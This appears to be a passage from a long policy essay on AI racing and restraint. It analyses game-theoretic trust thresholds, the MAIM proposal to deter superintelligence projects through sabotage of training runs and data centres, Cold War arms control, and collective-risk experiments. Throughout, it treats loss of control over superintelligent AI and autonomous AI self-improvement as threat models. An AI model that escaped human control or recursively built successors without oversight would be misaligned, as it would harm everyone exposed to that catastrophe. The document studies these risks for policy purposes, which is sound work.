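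| Number of players | All hold back, if each is 90% likely to | All hold back, if each is 99% likely to |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 98% |
| 5 | 59% | 95% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% |
| 20 | 12% | 82% |

A government with several rivals has to be confident that all of them will hold back. Required trust applies to a single rival, but it can serve as a rough guide here. A government that needs to be 71% sure that nobody else is racing will hold back with three rivals who are each 90% likely to do the same, because the chance that all three hold back is 73%. With a fourth such rival, the chance falls to 66% and the government races.

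The players probably won't decide independently, though, because each watches the others. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, show how this can help. In their model, the danger comes from advancing the technology, so it ends when every firm has stopped for good. Suppose the danger is already great enough that a firm would stop if all its rivals had stopped. If only one firm is still racing, it stops. If two are racing, each knows that if it stops, the other will too. The same reasoning applies to any number of firms.

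This gets a group of firms out of a stag hunt without a treaty, but only if everyone sees at once when a firm stops, stopping is permanent, and everyone knows that the others are rational. If firms are slow to learn that one has stopped, the first to stop falls behind and remains exposed to the danger while its rival carries on. Endless racing can then become an equilibrium.

Doubt about a rival's rationality weakens restraint more. Fudenberg and Koh consider two firms, each of which might be a "crazy type" that never stops. In one of their numerical examples, disaster comes after an average of one year of racing, and news that a rival has stopped takes an average of two years to arrive. Their formulas then imply that both firms always race if each gives the other less than about a 9% chance of being rational. Between 9% and 17%, they may both stop immediately or both race forever. At 50%,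 two rational firms have at most a 4% chance of never stopping.

These requirements are low because the danger in the example is extreme. They would be harder to meet with more firms, since one firm that never stops still endangers all the others. An agreement therefore has to cover every player that could reach superintelligence before the rest could respond. The number of such players depends on how expensive the technology remains.

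### Companies and elections

Groups within a state can have different interests, so a government might want restraint while the country's companies race each other. A company that counts only its own money has little to lose from a catastrophe compared with what it could win. Suppose a company is worth 1 today, would be worth 10 if it won safely, and nothing after a catastrophe. Its gain from winning (W) is then 9 and its loss from catastrophe (D) is 1, so its restraint threshold is 90%. The public would lose far more than the value of one company and might want to stop at 1%.

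The firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also care only about profit, but they can still keep to a safe pace if the danger threatens enough of it. Secrecy makes this harder, because companies develop models internally before they release them. In the earlier example, with profits discounted at 15% a year, firms facing a 5.5% annual risk can keep to the safe pace only if their work stays hidden for about a year or less. At a 7% risk, it can stay hidden for almost five years. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the time that work stays hidden.

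A government can pass a law that binds all of its own companies, which it can't do to a foreign rival. But it depends on those companies for much of its information about the danger. If the leading company asks for limits, its competitors may suspect that it wants to protect its position. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics have warned that intervention could mainly benefit established firms. Officials then have to discount a warning from a domestic company much as they would discount one from a rival state.

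Elections also separate leaders' interests from their country's. Roussel and colleagues mention the four-year cycle of American presidential elections, which can give short-term results more weight than the country's long-term interest. Suppose the benefits of racing, but only a third of the possible harm, would arrive during a president's term. If D is 9W for the country, it is only 3W for a president who ignores what happens afterwards, and the restraint threshold rises from 10% to 25%.

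An agreement also has to outlast the government that signed it. If each new administration is 90% likely to keep it, the agreement has a 66% chance of surviving four elections.

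## Restraint enforced by the threat of sabotage

No court can hold a great power to an agreement on AI, and a new government may drop one that its predecessor signed. A state that doesn't want to rely on its rival's word could instead threaten to sabotage any AI project it considers too dangerous. This is the idea behind mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

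"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that a state has two reasons to fear a rival's superintelligence project. If the project succeeds, the rival might overwhelm everyone else as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. If the rival loses control of the system, everyone is also in danger. Because both outcomes threaten the state's survival, the paper predicts that it will act before the rival finishes.

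A state could start with espionage, move on to covert operations that spoil a rival's training runs, and finally attack the rival's data centres physically. Strategists call this an escalation ladder. Each step shows that the state is willing to take the next one. If every state expected this response, none would dare to try for dominance.

The abstract of *Superintelligence Strategy* claims that MAIM "already describes" the position of the AI superpowers. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article by the same three authors, makes the weaker claim that such a standoff may begin soon. That is easier to defend. States can already spy on and damage each other's AI projects, but a threat deters only those who expect someone to carry it out. RAND's Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, finds that neither Washington nor Beijing seems to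 be thinking this way so far.

### A loss that a rival imposes

Sabotage is a rival's choice, so the threat of it can restrain even a government that doesn't believe a shared accident will happen. In the earlier example, side A put the chance of catastrophe at 20%, side B put it at 2%, and B raced whatever A did. If A could credibly threaten to wreck B's project, B might hold back without sharing A's fear of catastrophe.

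The threat of sabotage also applies to safe projects, because rivals fear losing the race as well as suffering an accident. If a developer solved the control problem, it would remove the shared danger, but its rivals would still have a reason to sabotage it.

For the threat to work, four things have to be true:

- The rival can see the project in time.
- It can stop the project, or delay it long enough to matter.
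- Both sides know roughly what would provoke an attack.
- An attack would not start a war worse than the danger it was meant to remove.

*Refining MAIM*, which David Abecassis wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, traces the idea to a 2023 article by Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky wanted an international ban on frontier AI development whose signatories would "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". According to Abecassis, such proposals assume that there is some level of progress that outsiders can detect and interrupt before anyone builds a system smarter than humans.

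### How often sabotage has to succeed

A small model, which none of these writers uses, shows what the threat has to achieve. Suppose a project is worth 10 to a state if it succeeds and costs 1 to attempt. If a rival stops it, the state loses a further 3, for instance in damaged equipment. Let s be the probability that the rival stops it. The project's expected value is then

10(1 − s) − 1 − 3s = 9 − 13s

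which is positive as long as s is below 9/13, or about 69%. A rival that could stop the project half the time would do a lot of damage without deterring anyone. The table shows how the required success rate changes with the further loss.

| Further loss if a rival stops the project | The project pays unless the rival stops it at least |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% of the time |
| 3 | 69% of the time |
| 10 | 45% of the time |
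| 35 | 20% of the time |

Mazarr, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller object in an earlier RAND commentary that a state loses about as much by halting its own programme as by having a rival destroy it. This objection is strongest when the project is already under way. The state cannot recover what it has spent, so if sabotage would destroy only the project, the state has nothing to lose by continuing, however likely sabotage is.

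Hendrycks and Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that a state which carried on would also have to pay to protect its project against increasingly severe attacks. Its refusal to negotiate would confirm its hostility and justify stronger measures. In the model, this raises the further loss. If that loss rose from 0 to 10, the threat would deter a project already under way if the rival had at least a 50% chance of stopping it. But a loss that large probably means a wider conflict, which is harder to threaten credibly.

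The model also assumes that a state that holds back gets 0. Suppose it has a 50% chance of losing the race to someone else, and that this defeat would cost it 10. Holding back is then worth −5, and a state whose project fails faces the same −5 on top of its other losses. To deter it, the rival now has to stop the project 78% of the time instead of 69%. As in most of the earlier models, fear of defeat makes restraint harder, so a state that wants to deter another has to show that it isn't racing itself.

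*Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends that the United States stay competitive in AI, which complicates its case for deterrence by sabotage. China could not easily tell whether an American threat of sabotage was meant to keep everyone from building superintelligence or to let the United States build it first.

### When a rival would carry out the threat

A state will attack only if the loss it expects to avert is greater than the cost it expects from retaliation. Take a state that is too far behind to race. With the symbols used earlier, its rival's project threatens it with an expected loss of (1 − p)L + pD. If an attack would work with probability e, and would provoke retaliation costing R with probability r, the state attacks if

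e[(1 − p)L + pD] > rR

Suppose D is 90, an attack would work half the time, and there is a 20% chance that it starts a war that causes a loss of 50. The expected loss from retaliation is then 10. The table shows the loss that the attack would avert.

| | L = 10 | L = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| **p = 0%** | 5 | 25 |
| **p = 20%** | 13 | 29 |

When L is 10, the state attacks only if it fears an accident, but when L is 50, it attacks whether or not it fears one. So the states that most fear defeat are the most likely to carry out the threat, and they would attack a safe project almost as readily as a dangerous one.

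If the chance of war rose from 20% to 60%, the expected cost would be 30 and the state would not attack in any of the four cases. The risk of war is Wildeford and Delaney's main worry in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. They point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, and if the US government knew this, it could ignore their threats of sabotage.

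Hendrycks and Khoja use the same American policy to argue that a threat can work without a precise trigger, because no rival seems keen to find out which cyberattack on American infrastructure would lead to nuclear retaliation. That may be true, but a rival that is afraid to attack the American power grid for this reason may also be afraid to attack the data centres of an American AI project.

A secret attack would be less likely to provoke retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney consider the difficulty of identifying an attacker a weakness of MAIM, since a state can't punish an unknown attacker. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM doesn't depend on punishment, and that a developer who expects sabotage has less reason to start, whoever the saboteur might be. They are right about this, but they also want early, mild attacks to warn the developer that it has crossed a line. The secrecy that makes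 retaliation less likely also makes this warning easier to miss, because the developer may take the damage for an ordinary technical fault.

### Knowing when to act

A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but Wildeford and Delaney doubt that any moment in AI development would be as clear. If the United States approached superintelligence in many small steps, China would have to choose one to fight over, although none would look much worse than the last. China might also not know how far the United States had progressed. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that reliable observation is harder than the MAIM proposal assumes.

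The disagreement is partly about what a state needs to observe. Satellites can show a data centre, but the danger depends on what runs inside it. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives reasons to think that China could find out. China is good at espionage, and American projects probably can't keep it from following their technical progress. But the paper adds that many influential people in China appear sceptical that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, so they might not be alarmed even if they saw everything American companies were doing.

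Hendrycks and Khoja propose a specific trigger for sabotage: an "intelligence recursion", in which AI research and development runs fully autonomously and AI systems design their successors. They think this is the most likely way for one state to get far ahead and also a likely way to lose control of AI, so fear of either outcome is a reason to set the trigger there.

It may be hard to tell when a project crosses the line into full autonomy. Rendall and colleagues judge that the early stages of this process have arguably begun, since AI coding agents now do much of the engineering at AI developers. A company that hands over a little more of the work each month might reach full autonomy without any visible change. To detect this, a rival would need to know how much the company's human researchers still contributed.

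Speed is another difficulty. Abecassis argues that a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before a rival could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months or years, and that states could choose an earlier trigger if those projections prove wrong. An earlier trigger would give more warning, but it would also expose more harmless projects to sabotage.

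Mistaken attacks weaken deterrence, because a state gains less by holding back if a rival may attack it anyway. Suppose a quarter of the states that hold back are attacked, and each attack lowers the victim's payoff by 4. In the original model, the rival must then stop real projects 77% of the time, instead of 69%, to deter them. Careful intelligence therefore helps the state making the threat as well as the innocent states it might attack by mistake.

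### Stopping a project or only delaying it

Hendrycks and Khoja believe states can already sabotage frontier projects. The hardware costs billions of dollars and fills data centres too large and hot to bury easily. Most AI companies have poor security, and the supply chains for advanced chips are fragile. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues think neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

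These claims are compatible, because interrupting one training run might take a single attack on one site, while ending a country's AI programme would mean destroying chips, factories and data centres across the country. Wildeford and Delaney note that the country could rebuild a destroyed data centre or move the training elsewhere. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write in *Against Racing to AGI* that an attack could halt work at one data centre almost instantly, but they expect deterrence to slow progress rather than stop it for good.

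The difference matters because a determined state can try again. If a rival has a 60% chance of stopping each attempt, the state in the model still has reason to keep trying, and it has a 92% chance of succeeding within five attempts. Delay is useful if researchers use the time to make the technology safer or governments use it to negotiate, but not if the saboteur uses it to finish its own system first.

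A state can also prevent a rival's dominance by stealing its model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rate the security of AI companies at about level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale whose top level would keep out the most capable states. They conclude that a state may be able to catch up by theft whenever it falls behind. A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, said theft is arguably a form of sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two states. But theft does not reduce the danger of an accident. A state that steals an unsafe system relieves its own fear of defeat, but two states then have that system instead of one.

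Hendrycks and Khoja also say that MAIM can be useful even if it never stops a state from pursuing superintelligence. A rival could reserve its worst threats for the riskiest methods and leave slower methods alone. Suppose the state in the model can choose between a recursion worth 10 and a slower project worth 6, and that its rival would stop the slower project only 10% of the time. If everything else in the model stays the same, the slower project has an expected value of 4.1. The state will choose it if the rival would stop the recursion more than about 38% of the time, whereas deterring a recursion with no alternative took 69%. So a rival that is far too weak to stop the race might still push the state toward a less dangerous method.

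### Could sabotage start a war?

Mazarr and his colleagues fear that each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia". Because nobody would know when the decisive moment had come, a false alarm could start a war. A state might also attack early, since a rival that reached superintelligence first could prevent any later attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the danger comes from superintelligence itself. A state that expects a rival to dominate it will consider attacking whether or not a doctrine exists. They think agreed steps, known triggers and regular talks would make such attacks less hasty. This is a fair answer to the charge that MAIM creates the motive for war, but it is less convincing on whether MAIM creates the means, because a state that adopts the doctrine has to prepare attacks and keep them ready, and its rival will notice the preparations.

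Researchers disagree about how likely a preventive attack would be. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, examines when a state might be tempted to go to war to secure the advantages of AGI or deny them to a rival. Burdette and Demelash consider such a war much less likely than Hendrycks and colleagues do.

Rendall and colleagues find reasons both to expect and to doubt that a state would attack a rival to stop its AI development. States have gone to war before to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. But superintelligence is still theoretical, and many policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. China and the United States also both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either attacking the other over an activity that looks harmless. That could change if one side's systems were clearly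 improving themselves very quickly. The United States accepted some risk of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and it might do so again to avoid permanent subjection. Taiwan adds to the danger because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and is already a possible cause of war.

They add that AI is hard to count, unlike planes or missiles, and that experts often misjudge what it can do. Two states could therefore enter a war that each expected to win. One might not know that its enemy had already broken into its computer systems.

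If disbelief in superintelligence prevents attacks, warnings about it could be dangerous. The newsletter Import AI describes this dilemma in discussing a later version of Burdette and Demelash's paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Policymakers can't prepare for powerful AI if nobody tells them about it, but those who believe in it are more likely to consider an attack.

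The effect of the warning depends on its content, though. A leader who believes that nobody could control superintelligence wants every project to stop, and a reliable agreement would satisfy him. If he instead believes that it would obey its owner and give that owner control of the world, he has a reason to attack his rival's project and continue his own. Advocates of restraint who stress how powerful the technology will be, so that governments take it seriously, may spread both beliefs.

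### Agreement or secrecy?

Hendrycks and Khoja present the threat of sabotage as a way to reach an agreement. They expect wary rivals to reject a voluntary halt unless each can detect and stop violations, and they think states would be slow to adopt verification without some pressure. Once both sides can see and damage each other's projects, they might prefer inspections to relying on spies and saboteurs.

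The threat of sabotage can also replace some trust, as early warning does. A government that could wreck a rival's secret project would not need to trust that rival as much before holding back, even if it might discover the project too late to catch up.

But a state under threat can hide its project instead of giving it up. Wildeford and Delaney describe how the United States might do this by protecting its data centres, concealing its progress, and promising massive retaliation for any attack. They admit that this strategy would be risky, but they don't think it is obviously riskier than MAIM without clear triggers, and it would keep an American victory possible.

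The model shows why a state might choose to conceal and protect its project. If a rival can stop the project 80% of the time, the project is worth −1.4 and the state gives it up. Suppose the state can spend another 2 on concealment and protection, which cuts the rival's chance to 50%. The project is then worth 0.5, and the state goes ahead. To prevent this, an agreement would have to be worth more than 0.5 to the state, perhaps because it included a share of the benefits from safer AI. Without such an offer, a threat could lead the state to hide a project that had been visible.

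One defender of MAIM, replying to Wildeford and Delaney, suggested that a state could deter a rival from building a large underground data centre by threatening to attack it during construction. Hendrycks and Khoja, who also defend MAIM, add that protecting a data centre takes money and time that the developer would rather spend on research. Both arguments are strongest while training needs enormous, visible sites. If developers learn to spread the work across many smaller sites, protection will become cheaper and an attacker will have fewer obvious targets.

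Some of MAIM's critics favour protecting AI programmes from attack. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and that the United States hide, disperse and harden parts of its own. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes deterring conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. Mutual assured destruction depended on neither side being able to win by striking first, and Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses this logic by deliberately keeping a first strike possible.

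The two camps disagree mainly about how superintelligence will arrive. Mazarr expects many small and uneven advances, with no moment at which one state could dominate the rest. If he is right, a protected AI industry would calm both sides, as missiles that can survive an attack do. Hendrycks and colleagues fear a sudden leap, in which case protecting a project would make it harder for others to stop the event they fear.

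Resilience is also a poor defence against a shared catastrophe, since hardening a data centre makes its operators no less likely to lose control of the AI they train there. Mazarr's strategy includes research on alignment and control and preparations for AI accidents, but these would help only if the accidents were small enough to survive.

A state might accept both inspections and the threat of sabotage if it were confident that nobody would attack while it kept its promises. That confidence would be hard to gain, since what inspectors learn could also help an attacker. The promise not to attack that Mazarr proposes could help if each side limited it to projects that stayed within agreed bounds. Governments would have to make this offer early, while the largest projects are still easy to see, because a state that has already hidden its project would have to reveal it to sign.

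## What nuclear arms control and experiments show

For about four decades, the United States and the Soviet Union knew that a war between them could destroy both. They sometimes limited their weapons and sometimes built more, so their rivalry is the best available test of whether fear of a shared loss restrains enemies.

In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin argued that enemies have a common interest in avoiding a war that neither wants. Schelling (2005), in an essay first published in 1960, rejected the idea that every Russian gain was an American loss: "We can both suffer losses, and this fact provides scope for cooperation."

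Schelling was especially worried about a war starting because each side expected the other to attack. Protecting missiles against a first strike makes such a war less likely, but it can mean building more of them. *The Future of Arms Control*, an article from 1961, grants that arms control might not reduce armaments at all. Arsenal size is therefore an imperfect measure of whether fear led to restraint, but it is the easiest one to follow. The table gives each country's stockpile to the nearest thousand warheads, excluding retired ones. The Soviet and Russian figures are estimates.

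| | United States | Soviet Union or Russia |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 26,000 | 3,000 |
| 1967 | 31,000 | 8,000 |
| 1972 | 27,000 | 14,000 |
| 1986 | 23,000 | 40,000 |
| 2025 | 4,000 | 4,000 |

### Cuba and the agreements of 1963

In October 1962, American aircraft photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. President Kennedy chose a naval blockade over an air strike. After almost two weeks, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles in return for a public promise not to invade Cuba and a secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey. Kennedy later told an adviser that he had thought the chance of war was between one in three and even.

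American superiority is the main rival explanation for this outcome. The United States had about eight times as many warheads as the Soviet Union and controlled the sea around Cuba, so Khrushchev had good reasons to back down even if he gave no thought to a shared catastrophe. But superiority doesn't explain why Kennedy agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. He was apparently willing to make a concession to avoid a war that his country might have "won". Fear had not stopped Khrushchev from sending missiles to Cuba, though, and it affected both men most when war seemed days away.

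Two agreements followed within a year of the Cuban missile crisis. The first, in June 1963, set up a hotline between the American and Soviet leaders, whose messages had taken hours to arrive during the crisis. The hotline cost little and gave neither side an advantage, so fear of an accidental war was enough for both governments to agree to it.

In August they signed a treaty with Britain that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty is the closest Cold War parallel to restraint based on fear of a shared accident, because fallout drifts across borders and harms people no matter which country carried out the test. Radioactive strontium had turned up in milk and children's teeth, and the public was alarmed.

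The 1963 treaty did not ban underground tests. Banning them would have required inspections, and the two sides could not agree on how many. The Americans wanted seven a year and the Soviets offered three. Tests in the atmosphere were much easier to detect from a distance. Both countries carried out more tests after 1963 than before, nearly all of them underground. The treaty could remove most of the shared harm while the competition continued because a bomb can be tested without fallout. Developers of superintelligence would need a similar way to get its benefits without the danger.

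Before the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, Kennedy announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as others did not. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that great powers could manage AI in a similar way, through what Cold War writers called graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, in which one side takes a small step and waits for the other to match it. The United States had just finished a large series of tests and could continue underground, so it would have lost little if the Soviets had not followed. A developer that paused work on frontier AI, by contrast, could lose its lead.

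### The missile defence treaty of 1972

By the late 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union were both working on systems to shoot down incoming missiles. A good enough defence would weaken the other side's ability to retaliate, and a government that expected to lose that ability might attack early or build many more missiles. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of May 1972, they each agreed to have no more than two defensive sites, with at most 100 interceptors at each site, and so in effect to leave most of their own people exposed to attack.

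Fear of mutual loss does seem to have restrained building in this case. But the fear already existed in 1967, when the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected an American proposal at a summit to limit missile defences. He saw nothing wrong with a weapon that only defended people. Before signing, the Soviet government had to accept the American theory of why defences were dangerous, or at least find other reasons to agree.

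The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had several causes. In 1967 the Soviet Union was still far behind in long-range missiles, and a freeze would have made its inferiority permanent. By 1972 it had caught up. Missile defences were also very expensive and might not have worked. The American programme survived a 1969 Senate vote only because the vice president broke a tie. By 1972 both countries also had satellites that could count missile silos and find the large radars a national defence would need. The treaty forbade either side to interfere with the other's satellites.

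Each country could have cancelled its defences without a treaty if cost had been the only concern. A concern for parity alone might have led the two to freeze everything at equal levels, which they did not do. A companion agreement froze the number of missile launchers for five years but did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry. Satellites could count launchers but could not see inside a missile's nose cone. Both sides fitted their missiles with several warheads each, and the competition moved from launchers to warheads.

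### More fear and more weapons

From 1972 to 1986, the Soviet stockpile nearly tripled. The American stockpile shrank as the armed forces retired old short-range weapons, but the number of American warheads that could reach the Soviet Union grew. Each government feared a nuclear war and also feared that the other might become able to win one. The second fear drove the buildup through what Jervis calls the security dilemma. A new missile that one side considered insurance could destroy the other side's missiles in their silos, so the other side built more.

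Fear of nuclear war was high in 1983, but it did not lead to more restraint, and neither the United States nor the Soviet Union stopped building nuclear weapons. In September, a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American missile attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be an error. In November, a NATO exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons alarmed some Soviet officials. The same month, American missiles that could reach Soviet territory in minutes began to arrive in West Germany, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the negotiations on such missiles.

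These events probably did affect Reagan, who later wrote that he was surprised to learn that Soviet leaders really feared an American attack. This matters for the argument about required trust, because a government that learns its rival is frightened has a reason to think the rival would welcome restraint.

### From the Geneva statement to the treaty of 1987

In November 1985, Reagan and the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, met in Geneva and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". In the terms used here, they were saying that D was much larger than W for both of them. They also said they would not seek military superiority.

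The statement alone proved little, but Reagan and Gorbachev gave evidence that they meant it when they signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in December 1987. The treaty banned all of both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, and each had sent inspectors to the other's bases.

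Reagan had proposed to eliminate the longer-range missiles in this group in 1981, and Moscow had refused. Fear of nuclear war can't explain why Moscow changed its answer, because that fear was at least as strong in 1983 as in 1987. Gorbachev wanted to spend less on weapons and more on a failing economy. He was also willing to admit foreign inspectors, which his predecessors had resisted for the reasons Coe and Vaynman describe. Supporters of the American deployment add that Moscow could gain from a ban only once there were American missiles to remove. The Chernobyl accident in April 1986 may also have contributed, since it showed Soviet leaders how hard it was to cope with even one damaged reactor.

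The steepest cuts to nuclear arsenals came after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. Nuclear war would have been just as terrible in 1995 as in 1985, so D had hardly changed, but L, the loss each side expected if the other came out ahead, had fallen.

The agreements also did not last as long as the fear. The United States left the missile defence treaty in 2002. McNamara lists several more recent losses, including the American withdrawal in 2019 from the 1987 treaty and Russia's suspension in 2023 of its part in New START, the last treaty to limit both countries' long-range weapons.

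### Using and building

In these episodes, fear kept countries from using nuclear weapons more reliably than it kept them from building them. In a preface to *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980), Schelling hoped that the book would have many more printings before anyone used an atomic weapon again. Nobody has used one in war since Nagasaki, although the American and Soviet stockpiles together grew to about 63,000 warheads.

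Luck may explain much of the 81 years without nuclear use. If the chance of use had been 1% every year, the chance of avoiding it for 81 years would have been 44%. Even at 3% a year, it would have been about 8%. The record makes a very high annual risk unlikely, but it can't show that fear kept the risk low. Historians also credit a taboo against using nuclear weapons, which may have restrained governments even when their enemy couldn't retaliate.

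How reassuring this is for AI depends on whether building superintelligence is more like firing a missile or making one. Papenhausen and Hunter Ash both think it is like firing one. If governments came to agree, the encouraging part of the nuclear record would apply. The growth of the arsenals would then be weak evidence against restraint, because the states that built thousands of warheads did not expect building them to be fatal in itself.

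But a missile launch takes a single order, and everyone who might give it knows what it would do, whereas superintelligence might arrive in the small steps that Wildeford and Delaney describe. Cold War leaders had seen photographs of Hiroshima, and their scientists could calculate the effects of a larger bomb. Nobody has seen a loss of control over AI destroy a city. A government that doubts the danger will treat each training run like building a weapon rather than launching one, and nuclear states showed little restraint in building weapons.

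AI also offers a different prize from nuclear weapons. McNamara points out that AI promises wide benefits in medicine and energy, and that private companies do much of the work, whereas governments tightly control nuclear weapons. A president who gave up a missile did not deprive voters of anything they would have used, but restraint in AI would have to compete with profits and cures, which are part of W.

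### Varying the danger in a laboratory

Experimenters can vary the danger of mutual loss in a game while keeping everything else the same, which nobody can do with the Cold War. Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues did this with groups of six students in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008). Each student had €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the group collected €120, everyone kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, everyone lost their remaining money with a probability set at 90%, 50% or 10%, with ten groups at each level.

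A fair share of the target was €20, so if everyone paid that, each student kept €20 for certain. The table compares this with what students could expect if nobody paid anything.

| Probability of losing everything | Kept if everyone pays a fair share | Expected if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

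The game has its own restraint threshold. Full cooperation leaves each student with €20. A student who pays nothing ends up with €20 more than that if lucky and €20 less if unlucky. W and D are therefore equal, so Papenhausen's formula gives a threshold of 50%. The students behaved roughly as the formula predicts. They failed below the threshold, nearly always failed at it, and did much better when the danger was far above it.

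These students ignored a 10% risk of losing some pocket money, when avoiding it would have cost them half of that money. This does not show that people ignore 10% risks in general. If D had been nine times W, a 10% risk would have been at the threshold.

The 90% groups are more worrying for the argument. Their members were in great danger, knew the exact risk, and could afford to avoid it, yet five of the ten groups narrowly missed the target. Some players had held back early in the hope that others would make up the difference, and in the last rounds the others could not or would not. Strong fear brought these five groups close to the target, but they gained nothing from coming close.

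### When nobody knows where the danger begins

The students in Milinski's experiment knew that €120 would make them safe. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested what happens when players do not know how much restraint is enough. They recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg and put them in 40 groups of ten.

Each student could buy up to 20 poker chips for the group, the first ten at €0.10 each and the next ten at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. In the simplest version, each member lost a further €15 if the group bought fewer than 150 chips. Other versions made the loss uncertain (between €10 and €20, with an average of €15), the number of chips needed uncertain (between 100 and 200), or both. After buying their chips, the students watched a computerised wheel settle the uncertain amounts. Before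 buying, each student could propose a target for the group and pledge a contribution, but the pledges were not binding.

| What the players did not know | Average chips pledged by a group | Average chips bought | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| The size of the loss | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| The number of chips needed | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

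Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not reduce cooperation, but cooperation broke down when the students did not know where the danger began, even though they proposed higher targets and pledged slightly more.

The payoffs explain why. When 150 chips are enough, a fair share is 15 chips, which cost €6. If everyone else buys 15, a student who buys none saves €6 but causes everyone, including himself, to lose €15. Each therefore wants to contribute if the others do, which makes the game a stag hunt. When the number needed could be anywhere between 100 and 200, one more chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to each student, so with the €0.05 payment the chip is worth €0.20 to its buyer but costs €1. The chip is worth €2 to the whole group. The uncertainty therefore makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, in which all the students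 would be better off buying chips up to 200, but each does better by leaving it to the others.

In the two versions with a known threshold, 98% of students bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, whereas most bought fewer when the threshold was uncertain. Talking helped students coordinate when they wanted the same thing, but otherwise it became a way to encourage others to contribute. Even with a known threshold, one student could cause a failure, and the two failures in those versions each came from a student who bought far fewer chips than promised.

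This may be the most important experimental result for AI, because nobody knows how capable a system has to be before its makers lose control of it. Papenhausen's model leaves out this difficulty by giving each side only two choices, to build superintelligence or not. Real developers choose how far to go, and each may think that the next model will probably be safe and that the gain from building it is certain.

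Whether the point of danger is known also helps explain why states avoided using nuclear weapons after 1945 but kept building them. They knew that the danger of use began with the first weapon, but they couldn't say how many warheads would make war likely, so they never had a strong reason to forgo the next missile.

The number of players also matters, but the experiment did not vary it. An expensive chip was worth €2 to the group, and each student received only a tenth of that. If two players had shared the €2, each would have received €1, which is what the chip cost. Two governments that dominate AI would each receive a much larger share of the benefit of their own restraint than each of ten companies would, so the result is a more serious warning about companies than about governments.

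Better science could help even if it left some uncertainty. Barrett and Dannenberg predicted in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* that groups would succeed when the range of possible thresholds was narrow and fail when it was wide, and a further experiment strongly supported this. The range in the first experiment was 100 chips, but with the payoffs above, an expensive chip repays its buyer only if the range is narrower than about 16. Estimates of when AI becomes dangerous are nowhere near that precise.

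*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reviews experiments in which even an uncertain threshold worked better than none. Barrett and Dannenberg's groups bought nearly 80 chips, although purely self-interested players would have been expected to buy none. Vague fear of a catastrophe may therefore slow AI development somewhat, but in the experiment partial restraint did not avert the catastrophe for any group.

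Governments could also set a limit themselves, such as a cap on the size of training runs. But slightly exceeding it would not itself cause a disaster, so the limit would hold only if other governments responded to violations. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend looking for such responses instead of relying on fear. Their example is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, which restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it. Each country then wanted to join as long as the others did. Refusing to sell advanced chips to countries outside an AI agreement might work the same way, except against a country that makes its own.

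### Small groups and large ones

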